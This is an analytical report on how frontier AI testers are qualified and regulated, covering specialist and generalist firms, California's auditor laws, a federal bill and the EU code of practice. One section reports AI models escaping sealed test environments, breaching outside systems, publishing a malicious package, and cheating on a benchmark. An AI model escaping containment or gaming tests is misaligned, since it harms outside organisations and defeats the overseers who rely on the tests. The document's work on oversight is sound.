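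Larkfield could probably learn to run a test like this fairly soon. With permission to use the questions, its staff could keep them secure, record the exact model and settings, and check the scoring. But they couldn't have written the questions. They also wouldn't be much help once every leading model outscored the experts, because a developer would learn very little from another high score. Someone would then need the virologists' help to write a harder test.

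SecureBio's more recent work is even harder to hand over to consulting and certification firms. According to Reuters, it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. METR (2026) reviewed the section on the dangers of automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its updated review. These reviewers judge whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, and someone who has never run such tests will find it hard to notice a missing experiment.

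### Where a large firm would be useful

Generalist firms have resources that the specialists lack, including large trained workforces, established audit methods, security-cleared staff and insurance. These are much more useful in some parts of an assessment than in others.

| Part of the assessment | How well it suits a generalist firm today |
|---|---|
| Writing the threat model and the tasks | Badly, unless the firm employs experts in the particular danger |
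| Getting the model's best performance | Badly. Few auditors or consultants have done it |
| Running an existing test | Fairly well, with training |
| Producing a human baseline | Well for recruiting and supervising participants, though specialists must choose the tasks |
| Reading transcripts | Fairly well for sorting and recording them, badly for spotting subtle cheating |
| Protecting secrets and hazardous material | Well |
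| Checking a developer's promises against its records | Well |
| Judging whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Badly without specialist help |

Some of METR's assessment work resembles an accounting firm's. For its review of a pilot risk report in 2025, METR read an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's staff, along with the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 hadn't crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming assumptions on which METR's assessment depended. A good auditor would ask for the record behind every answer on that checklist, but choosing which assumptions to include required METR's expertise.

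Consultants might also have been useful for METR's November report on Anthropic, which combined internal data with staff interviews. The report concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Consultancies routinely gather a client's figures, interview its staff and find discrepancies between the two. They would still need AI researchers to tell them what counts as progress. Anthropic redacted a lot of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

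Auditors' interviewing skills are useful only if the developer lets them talk to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She added that only two of OpenAI's four outside assessors seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. (OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.)

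Security is probably where large firms have the clearest advantage. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists the risks of outside testing, including stolen passwords, accidental leaks, and access that continues after the job has ended. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards that other industries already use, such as staff screening, accounts that expire automatically, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Big consultancies and audit firms follow similar rules when they work for banks and defence ministries. METR, which had an access key stolen in 2026, has far fewer people for such work.

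Accounting firms also have systems for checking whether their staff own shares in a client. These would help meet one of the conditions in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Staff with security clearances could read government intelligence about real attackers, which might improve a threat model. Insurance could compensate a developer whose secrets leaked. Offices in a hundred countries matter less, since most frontier developers are in a few cities.

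Large firms may also find it easier to keep work for rival developers separate. Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One proposal in their negotiations would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. A large firm could set up a separate team for each client, but a specialist firm with only two people who understand a subject might have to choose between clients.

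### Accenture's billion dollars

Accenture has the biggest commercial venture in this field so far. On 18 September 2026, it announced with Anthropic that it would supply embedded evaluators, led by Faculty, its specialist AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the team will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend).

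Anthropic and Accenture each said they "expect" to invest at least $1 billion over five years, although a Reuters report carried by CNA described them as "committing" the money. The two companies described its purpose differently. Anthropic referred to building capacity "in this area", which in context means independent evaluation. Accenture referred to investing in "AI safety", which could include a lot of ordinary consulting on how to use AI responsibly.

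A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But it is a large sum for AI testing. If Accenture spent a tenth of its share on dangerous-capability tests, the $20 million a year would exceed the total contributions METR received in 2024.

Faculty's record is harder to assess than its budget. Accenture completed its purchase of the British company on 16 March 2026, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Accenture calls Faculty a "recognized expert" in testing models for some of the world's leading AI labs, but doesn't name a lab, a model or a published result in its announcement. The only project it names is an early warning system that Faculty helped develop for Britain's National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic. That was serious AI work, but it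 isn't evidence that Faculty can test whether a model could attack a power station.

Faculty may have done excellent tests that outsiders cannot read, because developers' contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. An accreditation body's assessors could examine confidential reports and question the people who wrote them, then publish a judgement about Faculty's competence without revealing the client's secrets.

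Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, but METR was the first to receive employee-like access. Anthropic told Reuters in October that its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

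Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, and Accenture is free to evaluate other developers too. The two companies also sell AI together. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they were setting up a business group of about 30,000 Accenture professionals trained to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition.

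OpenAI instead chose specialists for all four assessor roles in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests why. Its team will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. A consultancy new to the field would struggle to come up with these questions, and even more to answer them. Apollo Research can build on earlier experiments it ran with OpenAI on the same subject.

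### Accounting firms, TÜV companies and UL Solutions

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting firms, all sell services for checking AI. Deloitte markets its work as Trustworthy AI and KPMG as Trusted AI, while EY and PwC both use the name Responsible AI. In this work, the firms mostly review how a client manages its AI, test the controls around a system, and advise on what to fix. For example, a bank might ask one of these firms whether its loan-approval software treats applicants consistently and whether the right managers approved it.

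The TÜV companies are German firms that inspect and certify things such as cars, lifts and industrial machinery. Several of them jointly own TÜV AI.Lab, founded in 2023, which works on how to assess AI systems against technical and legal requirements. UL Solutions, an American company best known for the UL mark on electrical goods, has extended its product-safety work to products that contain AI.

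These companies have more experience with physical testing than the accounting firms do, and their engineers are used to making a product fail in a laboratory. But the product usually has a defined purpose, so an engineer can check, for example, whether the AI in a lift controller ever opens the doors between floors. A frontier model has no defined purpose, so the tester has to work out what harmful uses someone might find for it. Hurel and colleagues draw a related distinction between evaluations of frontier models and conformity assessments of finished AI systems, which check whether a system meets the requirements for its sector.

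None of these firms appears to be named in any published dangerous-capability test of a frontier model. None is among the evaluators that Anthropic named in October or the embedded assessors that OpenAI chose in November. Some may have done confidential work, but a government deciding today whether to approve PwC or TÜV SÜD for biological-weapons tests would have to rely mainly on the firm's reputation for other kinds of work.

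### Can a firm buy the expertise?

Large firms can reasonably reply that they regularly enter new fields by buying a company, hiring experts or paying a subcontractor. Accenture has already taken this approach.

Buying a specialist company is the quickest way for a firm to gain testing expertise, because it gets people who are used to working together, along with their methods and software. If Faculty is as good as Accenture claims, Accenture became a capable tester as soon as it bought the company. The risk is that the knowledge belongs to perhaps a few dozen people, who can resign. Those people also need the authority to delay a report, for example if they want three more weeks to get the best out of a model but an Accenture manager has promised the client results on Friday. An acquisition also doesn't increase the total number of experts unless the new owner trains more.

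Hiring is slower. METR has struggled to fill posts despite its high salaries. A large consultancy could match those salaries, but some researchers will care more about having expert colleagues and the freedom to publish. Hiring one person skilled at elicitation wouldn't be enough for Larkfield either, because nobody else in the firm could tell whether that person had done the job well.

Subcontracting might suit biology best, since few commercial firms will have enough work to employ a team of virologists. Larkfield could hold the contract, protect the material and check the records while an organisation like SecureBio designed and interpreted the test. The arrangement fails if Larkfield endorses a result it can't question, such as a low score from a model that was given poor tools.

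A specialist could also lead the work, with a large firm handling security, participants and records. This seems more natural for a new kind of test, since the people who understand the danger would decide when the work was finished. Either way, an accreditation should specify which team is competent and for what, because a finding that Faculty's testers are good would not show whether the rest of Accenture's staff of about 799,000 are.

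Generalist firms can acquire the ability to test for dangerous capabilities, and one may already have done so, but they can't get it from their existing audit business. Approval should therefore depend on examining the team that would do the work, ideally with a practical test.

### When models got out of the test

Several failures in 2026 showed that specialists need examining too. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity test environments that were meant to be sealed, and had then entered outside organisations' real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three models were involved and that the misconfigured tests went back to April, although Anthropic didn't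 disclose them until 30 July. One of the models published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public code library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic had run some of the tests with Irregular, a contractor that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations. Whoever made the mistakes, the tests involved a leading AI developer and a specialist firm. Separately, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. These cases make it hard to argue that only commercial newcomers are dangerous.

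They do suggest that a tester should have to prove its environment is closed. Before a test begins, someone who didn't build the environment should try to get out of it, and try again whenever the set-up changes, because one wrong setting can make a well-designed environment insecure. During the test, any unexpected outbound traffic should trigger an alert to the person who can stop the run. Staff should read the logs soon afterwards. The tester also needs a plan for warning any outside organisation whose systems a model reaches, and insurance to cover the damage.

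An accreditor who visited once a year would miss most of the environments that a tester builds. It would learn more by watching how staff check a new environment, or by planting a harmless gap in one and seeing whether they find it.

Trying to get out of a closed network is also ordinary work for a good penetration tester. A firm that can't measure a model's hacking ability could still check a specialist's test environment for ways out before the model goes in. The firm would have to adapt its methods, because an AI agent may try more routes than a human attacker, and faster. But commercial security firms could start doing this work now, before they can run the whole test.

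## How do American laws and bills decide who may test?

A security firm generally needs no official permission to sell testing of frontier AI models in the United States. That will start to change in California, the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of auditors, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary title for auditors that can show expertise in AI risk. Illinois has its own law, and a bill in Congress would license assessors nationally.

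### Regulation as a service that companies buy

The plan to license private assessors owes a lot to an idea called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), building on their 2019 proposal. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They propose that the government decide what result it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would choose their own methods and compete for clients. The government would supervise the regulators and take away the licence of any that failed to achieve that result.

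A government might want self-driving cars to cause no more than a set number of serious injuries per million miles. One private regulator might require certain sensors, and another might monitor every car remotely. The government could compare injury rates among the regulators' clients, and a regulator that found a cheaper way to prevent injuries would win business.

This is harder to do for frontier AI, because the results that people fear most are rare. Suppose ten developers each operated for five years without a catastrophe, giving the government 50 developer-years of data. If each developer had a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of such a record would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. The record would be decent evidence against risks above 6%, but very weak evidence against a risk of 1% or 2%, which would still be alarming. So the government would have to judge the private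 regulators by how they work, which would require officials who understand the tests. Competition could also favour whichever regulator demands least of its clients, unless the government is quick to revoke licences.

Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman heads, turned the idea into a legislative campaign and sponsored SB 813. It calls the private assessors independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Fathom's approach relied more on rewards than on compulsion. Under an early version of the bill, in 2025, a developer could choose whether to seek approval from a private body, and approval would have given it some protection in injury lawsuits. A later version, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, would have set up a state commission to write two levels of standards, the lower for compliance with the law and the higher for AI systems that went substantially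 beyond it. The legislature dropped the commission and the two levels before it passed the bill.

California has therefore adopted only part of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. It will approve private assessors, but no company has to hire one.

### Who has to register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

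The definition describes a process audit and seems to leave out most dangerous-capability tests. If a developer hires Larkfield to check whether the developer has followed its published safety framework, Larkfield has to register. This is a covered audit because a 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such frameworks. If the developer instead asks Larkfield to test how many hacking tasks a new model can solve, Larkfield probably doesn't need to register, because it is measuring the model rather than a control that state law requires.

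Some cases will fall in between. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to run a hacking test before every release, and an auditor might repeat the test to check that the developer did it properly. The agency can write regulations and may have to decide how to classify such work. But as the law stands, a firm could probably sell tests for biological-weapons risk in California in 2030 without appearing on any state list.

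To register, Larkfield must pay an annual fee and give the agency:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

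The last item is the most informative. The agency will publish it, so a specialist could read Larkfield's procedure and point out that Larkfield has no good evidence for its methods. But Larkfield may redact trade secrets, and a firm with weak methods has a reason to claim that they are trade secrets.

AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to judge whether the procedure is any good. The agency must display a notice that registration isn't a state endorsement. But Larkfield must show its registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and customers may take the number for a mark of quality.

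### Rules for registered auditors

Registered auditors must make sure that the people on each audit collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. They must also follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. But the state would normally learn of a violation only after the audit, and only if somebody complained.

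The independence rules are more specific. An auditor can't take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. The wording is broad enough to raise questions about Accenture's joint business with Anthropic and METR's social ties to AI companies. Neither organization would automatically be disqualified, and each would need to register only if it did a covered audit.

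An auditor also can't evaluate its own work. If Larkfield designs a developer's incident-reporting system, it can't later audit that system. This rule matters a lot for consultancies and accounting firms, which often earn fees advising the companies they could audit. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a large firm may have to decide early which ones to advise and which to audit.

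Other rules apply to individuals. Someone who worked for the developer in the past 12 months can't join an audit of anything they had material responsibility for there. Someone working on an audit can't look for a job with the developer until their part in it is over. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the developer. The final law has no such wait, so an auditor could spend the last weeks of an audit planning to apply for a job with the developer, then apply days after finishing.

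The report on a covered audit must set out the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them. It must also describe whether the developer followed its own safety protocols and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for any deficiencies. The report must disclose the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This rule is valuable because an auditor who got only three days with a system and no chance to interview staff would have to disclose both limits.

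However, the auditor has to give the report only to the developer. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so a customer or journalist may never learn about the missing interviews. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

Enforcement depends heavily on insiders. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditing firm can't punish an employee who does so with reasonable cause to believe the firm broke the rules. The agency may then investigate, remove the firm from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. The firm gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest its removal.

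### A different route for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register too, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting the independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. These include California's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' ethical code and standards for attestation, in which an accountant reports on whether a client's claim is reliable. Following the profession's standards also satisfies the bill's rules on the contents of the report, as long as the report covers the required subjects.

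On independence this is reasonable, since the profession's own rules are probably stricter in places than anything AB 1405 requires of other firms.

Relying on the accounting profession's code is harder to justify on competence. The code requires accountants to be competent, but it wasn't written with AI models in mind. An accounting firm's partners could sincerely believe that a team with 20 years' experience of auditing financial controls was competent to judge a developer's safeguards against biological weapons. If someone complained and the agency found a violation, the case would go to the California Board of Accountancy, which would investigate under its existing procedures and report back. The board can recognize a careful audit, but it would need outside help to decide whether the team should have included a virologist.

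### How an auditor becomes an IVO

SB 813, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets a higher bar for auditors that choose to become independent verification organizations (IVOs). They must satisfy the Government Operations Agency that they have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. This expertise is much closer to what dangerous-capability testing requires.

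An applicant has to submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency will write the detailed criteria. At a minimum, it must consider whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of a model and identify suitable methods
- employs "or otherwise" engages people with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
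- is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

The words "or otherwise" would allow Larkfield to apply with a subcontractor's virologists rather than its own, so the agency would have to ask whether anyone at Larkfield could question the virologists' results.

SB 813 omits two common parts of accreditation. It doesn't require applicants to demonstrate a test while an expert watches, or the agency to list the subjects in which an IVO is competent. A firm with excellent hackers but no biologists might receive the same title as SecureBio. The agency could fix both problems in its criteria.

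Some of the wording will also need interpretation. The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. On a strict reading, this would exclude a laboratory that only tests models. But another clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law, which suggests that legislators wanted to include such laboratories. The criteria also refer to a model "in operation". It's unclear whether this includes a model that the developer is still training or using only internally, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

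The agency must consult widely on all this and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know a lot about what a good test involves, but they will also help choose the criteria for who may assess their employers. Drawing them from rival companies won't help much if all the companies would prefer more lenient assessors.

Where practicable, the agency must also align its criteria with existing audit standards and let companies reuse earlier reports that meet substantially similar requirements. Mondaq expects savings for organisations that already have audits under frameworks such as ISO 42001, though someone would first have to check for gaps between the old and new requirements. The gap would be very large for dangerous capabilities, since an ISO 42001 audit may not include any tests of a model.

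### Fees, suspension and lawsuits

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it can't accept payment that depends on the result. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a favourable report or withhold the final instalment after a bad one, though it can still hire somebody else next year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, said that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

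The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It has to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

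This list is sensible, but applying it will require judgement. If the agency suspended every evaluator that had a security incident like METR's stolen access key, it could lose some of the best ones and discourage the rest from reporting incidents. But developers would have good reason not to trust IVOs with their secrets if the agency never suspended anyone.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its methods, changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence, and changes to the information in its application. It doesn't have to include the results of the IVO's model tests. The IVO may redact sensitive material if it explains what kind of material it removed and why.

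SB 813 gives developers only a small reward for being audited. If someone sues a developer over harm that its AI caused, an audit under one of the standards identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may count the audit in the developer's favour. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored its auditor's warning about a weakness, because the injured person's lawyers would probably want the jury to hear about it.

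This clause also refers only to the standard used for the audit, not to an IVO. A developer might argue that an audit by an ordinary registered firm should count too if the firm followed that standard. If courts agreed, developers would have even less reason to pay extra for an IVO.

### Nobody has to be audited

SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit, and AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them. A frontier developer could therefore comply with both laws without giving any outsider access. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading on this point.

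The laws still make compulsory testing easier to introduce, because a later law could simply order developers to use an IVO. But no IVO exists yet. If legislators make testing compulsory before many good firms have qualified, the agency will be under pressure to designate enough firms to do the work, whatever their quality.

Newsom sped things up on 18 September 2026. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward two of the three main dates.

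| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered firms | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Mondaq's summary gives both May and December 2027 for the register. The order shows that December is correct and the May date applies to IVOs. So there should be about 13 months in which auditors can register but don't have to. Buyers could use that time to compare the procedures of firms that register early.

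The earlier dates in Newsom's order are less secure than the ones in the laws. The order creates no rights enforceable against the state, so an auditor couldn't use it to sue if the agency were late. Both deadlines also fall after Newsom leaves office, and his successor could change them.

### What California's advisers want next

The same order told the agency to consult national experts and recommend stronger laws by 16 November. The agency had to consider whether large frontier developers should have IVOs working inside their laboratories, and whether IVOs should verify the safety documents that the developers already file with the state. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes well beyond SB 813. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four expert advisers, including Hadfield.

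The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and carry out continuing assessments. Developers would have to give the IVOs enough access to do this, and the IVOs would send the state their unredacted findings. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

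Under SB 813, a firm can test models without being an IVO, developers can refuse to be tested, and the state doesn't automatically see the results. The recommendations would change all three. California could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reported, and a firm without a licence couldn't do the compulsory work. Approval could then give testers the access they say they lack.

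These proposals are much closer to Hadfield and Clark's original scheme, in which developers must buy assessments, private assessors choose the methods, and assessors can lose their licences. One important difference is that the report recommends California consider assigning assessors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Assignment would remove much of that pressure, but it would also remove much of the competition, because assessors would no longer win work by being better than their rivals unless the officials assigning them could recognise good testing.

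The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a planned public cloud-computing service called CalCompute. Taxing audits seems odd if the aim is more testing, because developers would pay a larger surcharge for more thorough audits. At 5%, for example, a developer would pay an extra $50,000 on a $1 million audit and $500,000 on a $10 million one. A flat charge on each large developer would raise money without making careful work more expensive. CalCompute might help academic testers who can't afford enough computing power, but it wouldn't train new testers.

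All of this is only advice, and the legislature would have to pass new laws to put it into effect. Members return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quoted didn't mention licensed assessors. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation, but that doesn't mean it supports every recommendation.

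### Congress and Illinois

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would bring IVOs into federal law. It would require audits for some developers and a licensed IVO for others. There is a good case for this division while skilled testers are scarce, provided that the most dangerous models face the stricter requirement. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, review the market for assessors every year. The review could show whether there were enough competent firms, or whether a few had taken most of the work.

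The bill also covers preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject, which could matter as much as the licensing rules. Broad preemption could make California's work on IVO criteria largely redundant, while narrow preemption could require a firm to maintain both a federal licence and a state designation. A single national system would be simpler for developers, but states could no longer demand more if the national licence turned out to be easy to get.

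The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then has to be reintroduced.

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits from 2028 under its SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with California and New York as states whose frontier AI laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Checking whether a company has met such duties is mainly a process audit. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likewise compares AI auditors, who verify safety protocols and legal compliance, to financial accounting firms.

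Larkfield might be able to do a useful audit of that kind by 2028, for example by checking whether a developer reported its incidents on time. It would still need specialists to judge the developer's tests.

California's measures and the federal bill compare as follows.

| Measure | Who must be tested or audited | Who may do it | Proof of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (law) | Nobody | Only registered auditors for covered audits, from 2029. Anyone for other tests | Published qualifications and methods, with no required check before registration. Accountants can rely on their profession's standards |
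| SB 813 (law) | Nobody | IVOs, but other firms may test too | An application showing technical expertise, methods and independence |
| California's November report (recommendations) | Major frontier developers, at every stage | Licensed IVOs, which the state might assign | A licence that the state can revoke for weak expertise or independence |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Some developers need an audit, others a licensed IVO | Auditors or licensed IVOs, depending on the developer | A licence, in the case of IVOs |

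## How do the EU and the UK decide who is qualified?

The European Union has a process for officially approving AI assessors, but it doesn't cover frontier models. The EU's AI Act regulates finished AI systems separately from the general-purpose models behind them, and only some of those systems need an approved assessor. Frontier developers that follow the EU's code of practice choose their own outside testers, and the code lets them go without one if they can't find anyone qualified. Britain has no comparable law, and its government wants to start by approving individuals rather than firms.

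### Notified bodies

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* divides these into two groups. One is AI that acts as a safety component in a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device. The other is AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics (recognising or categorising people by their physical features).

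The maker has to show that a high-risk system meets the rules before selling it. Many makers can assess their own systems. According to Digital Magazin's *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung*, a German trade article, they need an outside assessor when the AI is part of a product that other EU rules already cover, such as a ventilator. Some biometric systems need one as well. The EU calls these assessors notified bodies because a national authority notifies the European Commission, the EU's executive, that they are qualified.

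Suppose Larkfield wants to become a notified body for facial recognition. It would normally get accredited by a national body first, through much the same process as at UKAS, though the Act also lets firms offer other evidence of competence. A national authority then decides whether Larkfield meets the Act's requirements on independence, competence, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity (reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 126*). If it does, the authority notifies the Commission and the other EU countries, which have a short time to object. The Commission gives Larkfield an identification number and adds the firm to a public list, which must show the activities each notification covers (reproduced in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*).

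It is unclear how many firms have completed all these steps for AI. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric system. DEKRA called itself the first certification body accredited for such systems under the Act. But accreditation comes before notification, and DEKRA didn't mention a notification or an identification number in its announcement.

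DEKRA urged manufacturers to get their certificates before the rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In July the EU postponed the rules to December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU has already run short of notified bodies for medical devices, so the extra time may be useful. The delay also gives manufacturers less reason to pay for an assessment now, and certification firms may put off hiring until manufacturers start paying.

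Even a long list of notified bodies would be weak evidence that Europe could test frontier models. DEKRA's accreditation covers systems that identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions. A tester can measure how often such a system misidentifies a face without knowing about biological weapons or how to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model.

### How the EU supervises frontier models

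The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. A developer doesn't need a notified body's certificate before releasing one. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

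Developers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the law. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

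Signatories must assess at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory evaluates it for these risks. The signatory must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" do their own evaluations, unless one of two exceptions applies.

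One exception is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. This seems sensible, because outside testers' time is better spent on models with new capabilities. The other exception is for developers that search for a qualified evaluator but fail to appoint one.

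### Who counts as qualified under the code?

An adequately qualified evaluator needs three things:

- significant expertise in the particular risk, plus skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security
- an agreement to protect commercial secrets, if it needs access to them.

The emphasis on the particular risk is a strength because a firm of excellent hackers wouldn't qualify to test models for biological weapons risks. Under California's SB 813, that firm could receive the same title as a firm of virologists.

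The code also suggests qualifications for individual evaluators, such as a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. For cyberattacks, Larkfield could probably hire penetration testers who meet the three-year requirement. But the firm would still need experience in evaluating models, which is hard to get without already being hired to evaluate one.

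The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator also needs suitable policies on conflicts of interest. Accenture and Anthropic sell AI together, but this work is a small part of Accenture's revenue, so Accenture could argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. A five-person specialist that earned half its income from testing Anthropic's models would find that harder to argue.

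No public body decides in advance who meets these criteria. The developer picks an evaluator and explains the choice in a report to the AI Office, which normally receives it by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report has to justify the release, but it doesn't have to explain why the evaluator was qualified. The AI Office could therefore find out three weeks after the model's release that the evaluator was a poor choice.

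The code sets stricter standards for working conditions. External evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, relevant information, and enough computing power. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When a developer can't find an evaluator

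To use the exception for a failed search, a developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions for the exception.

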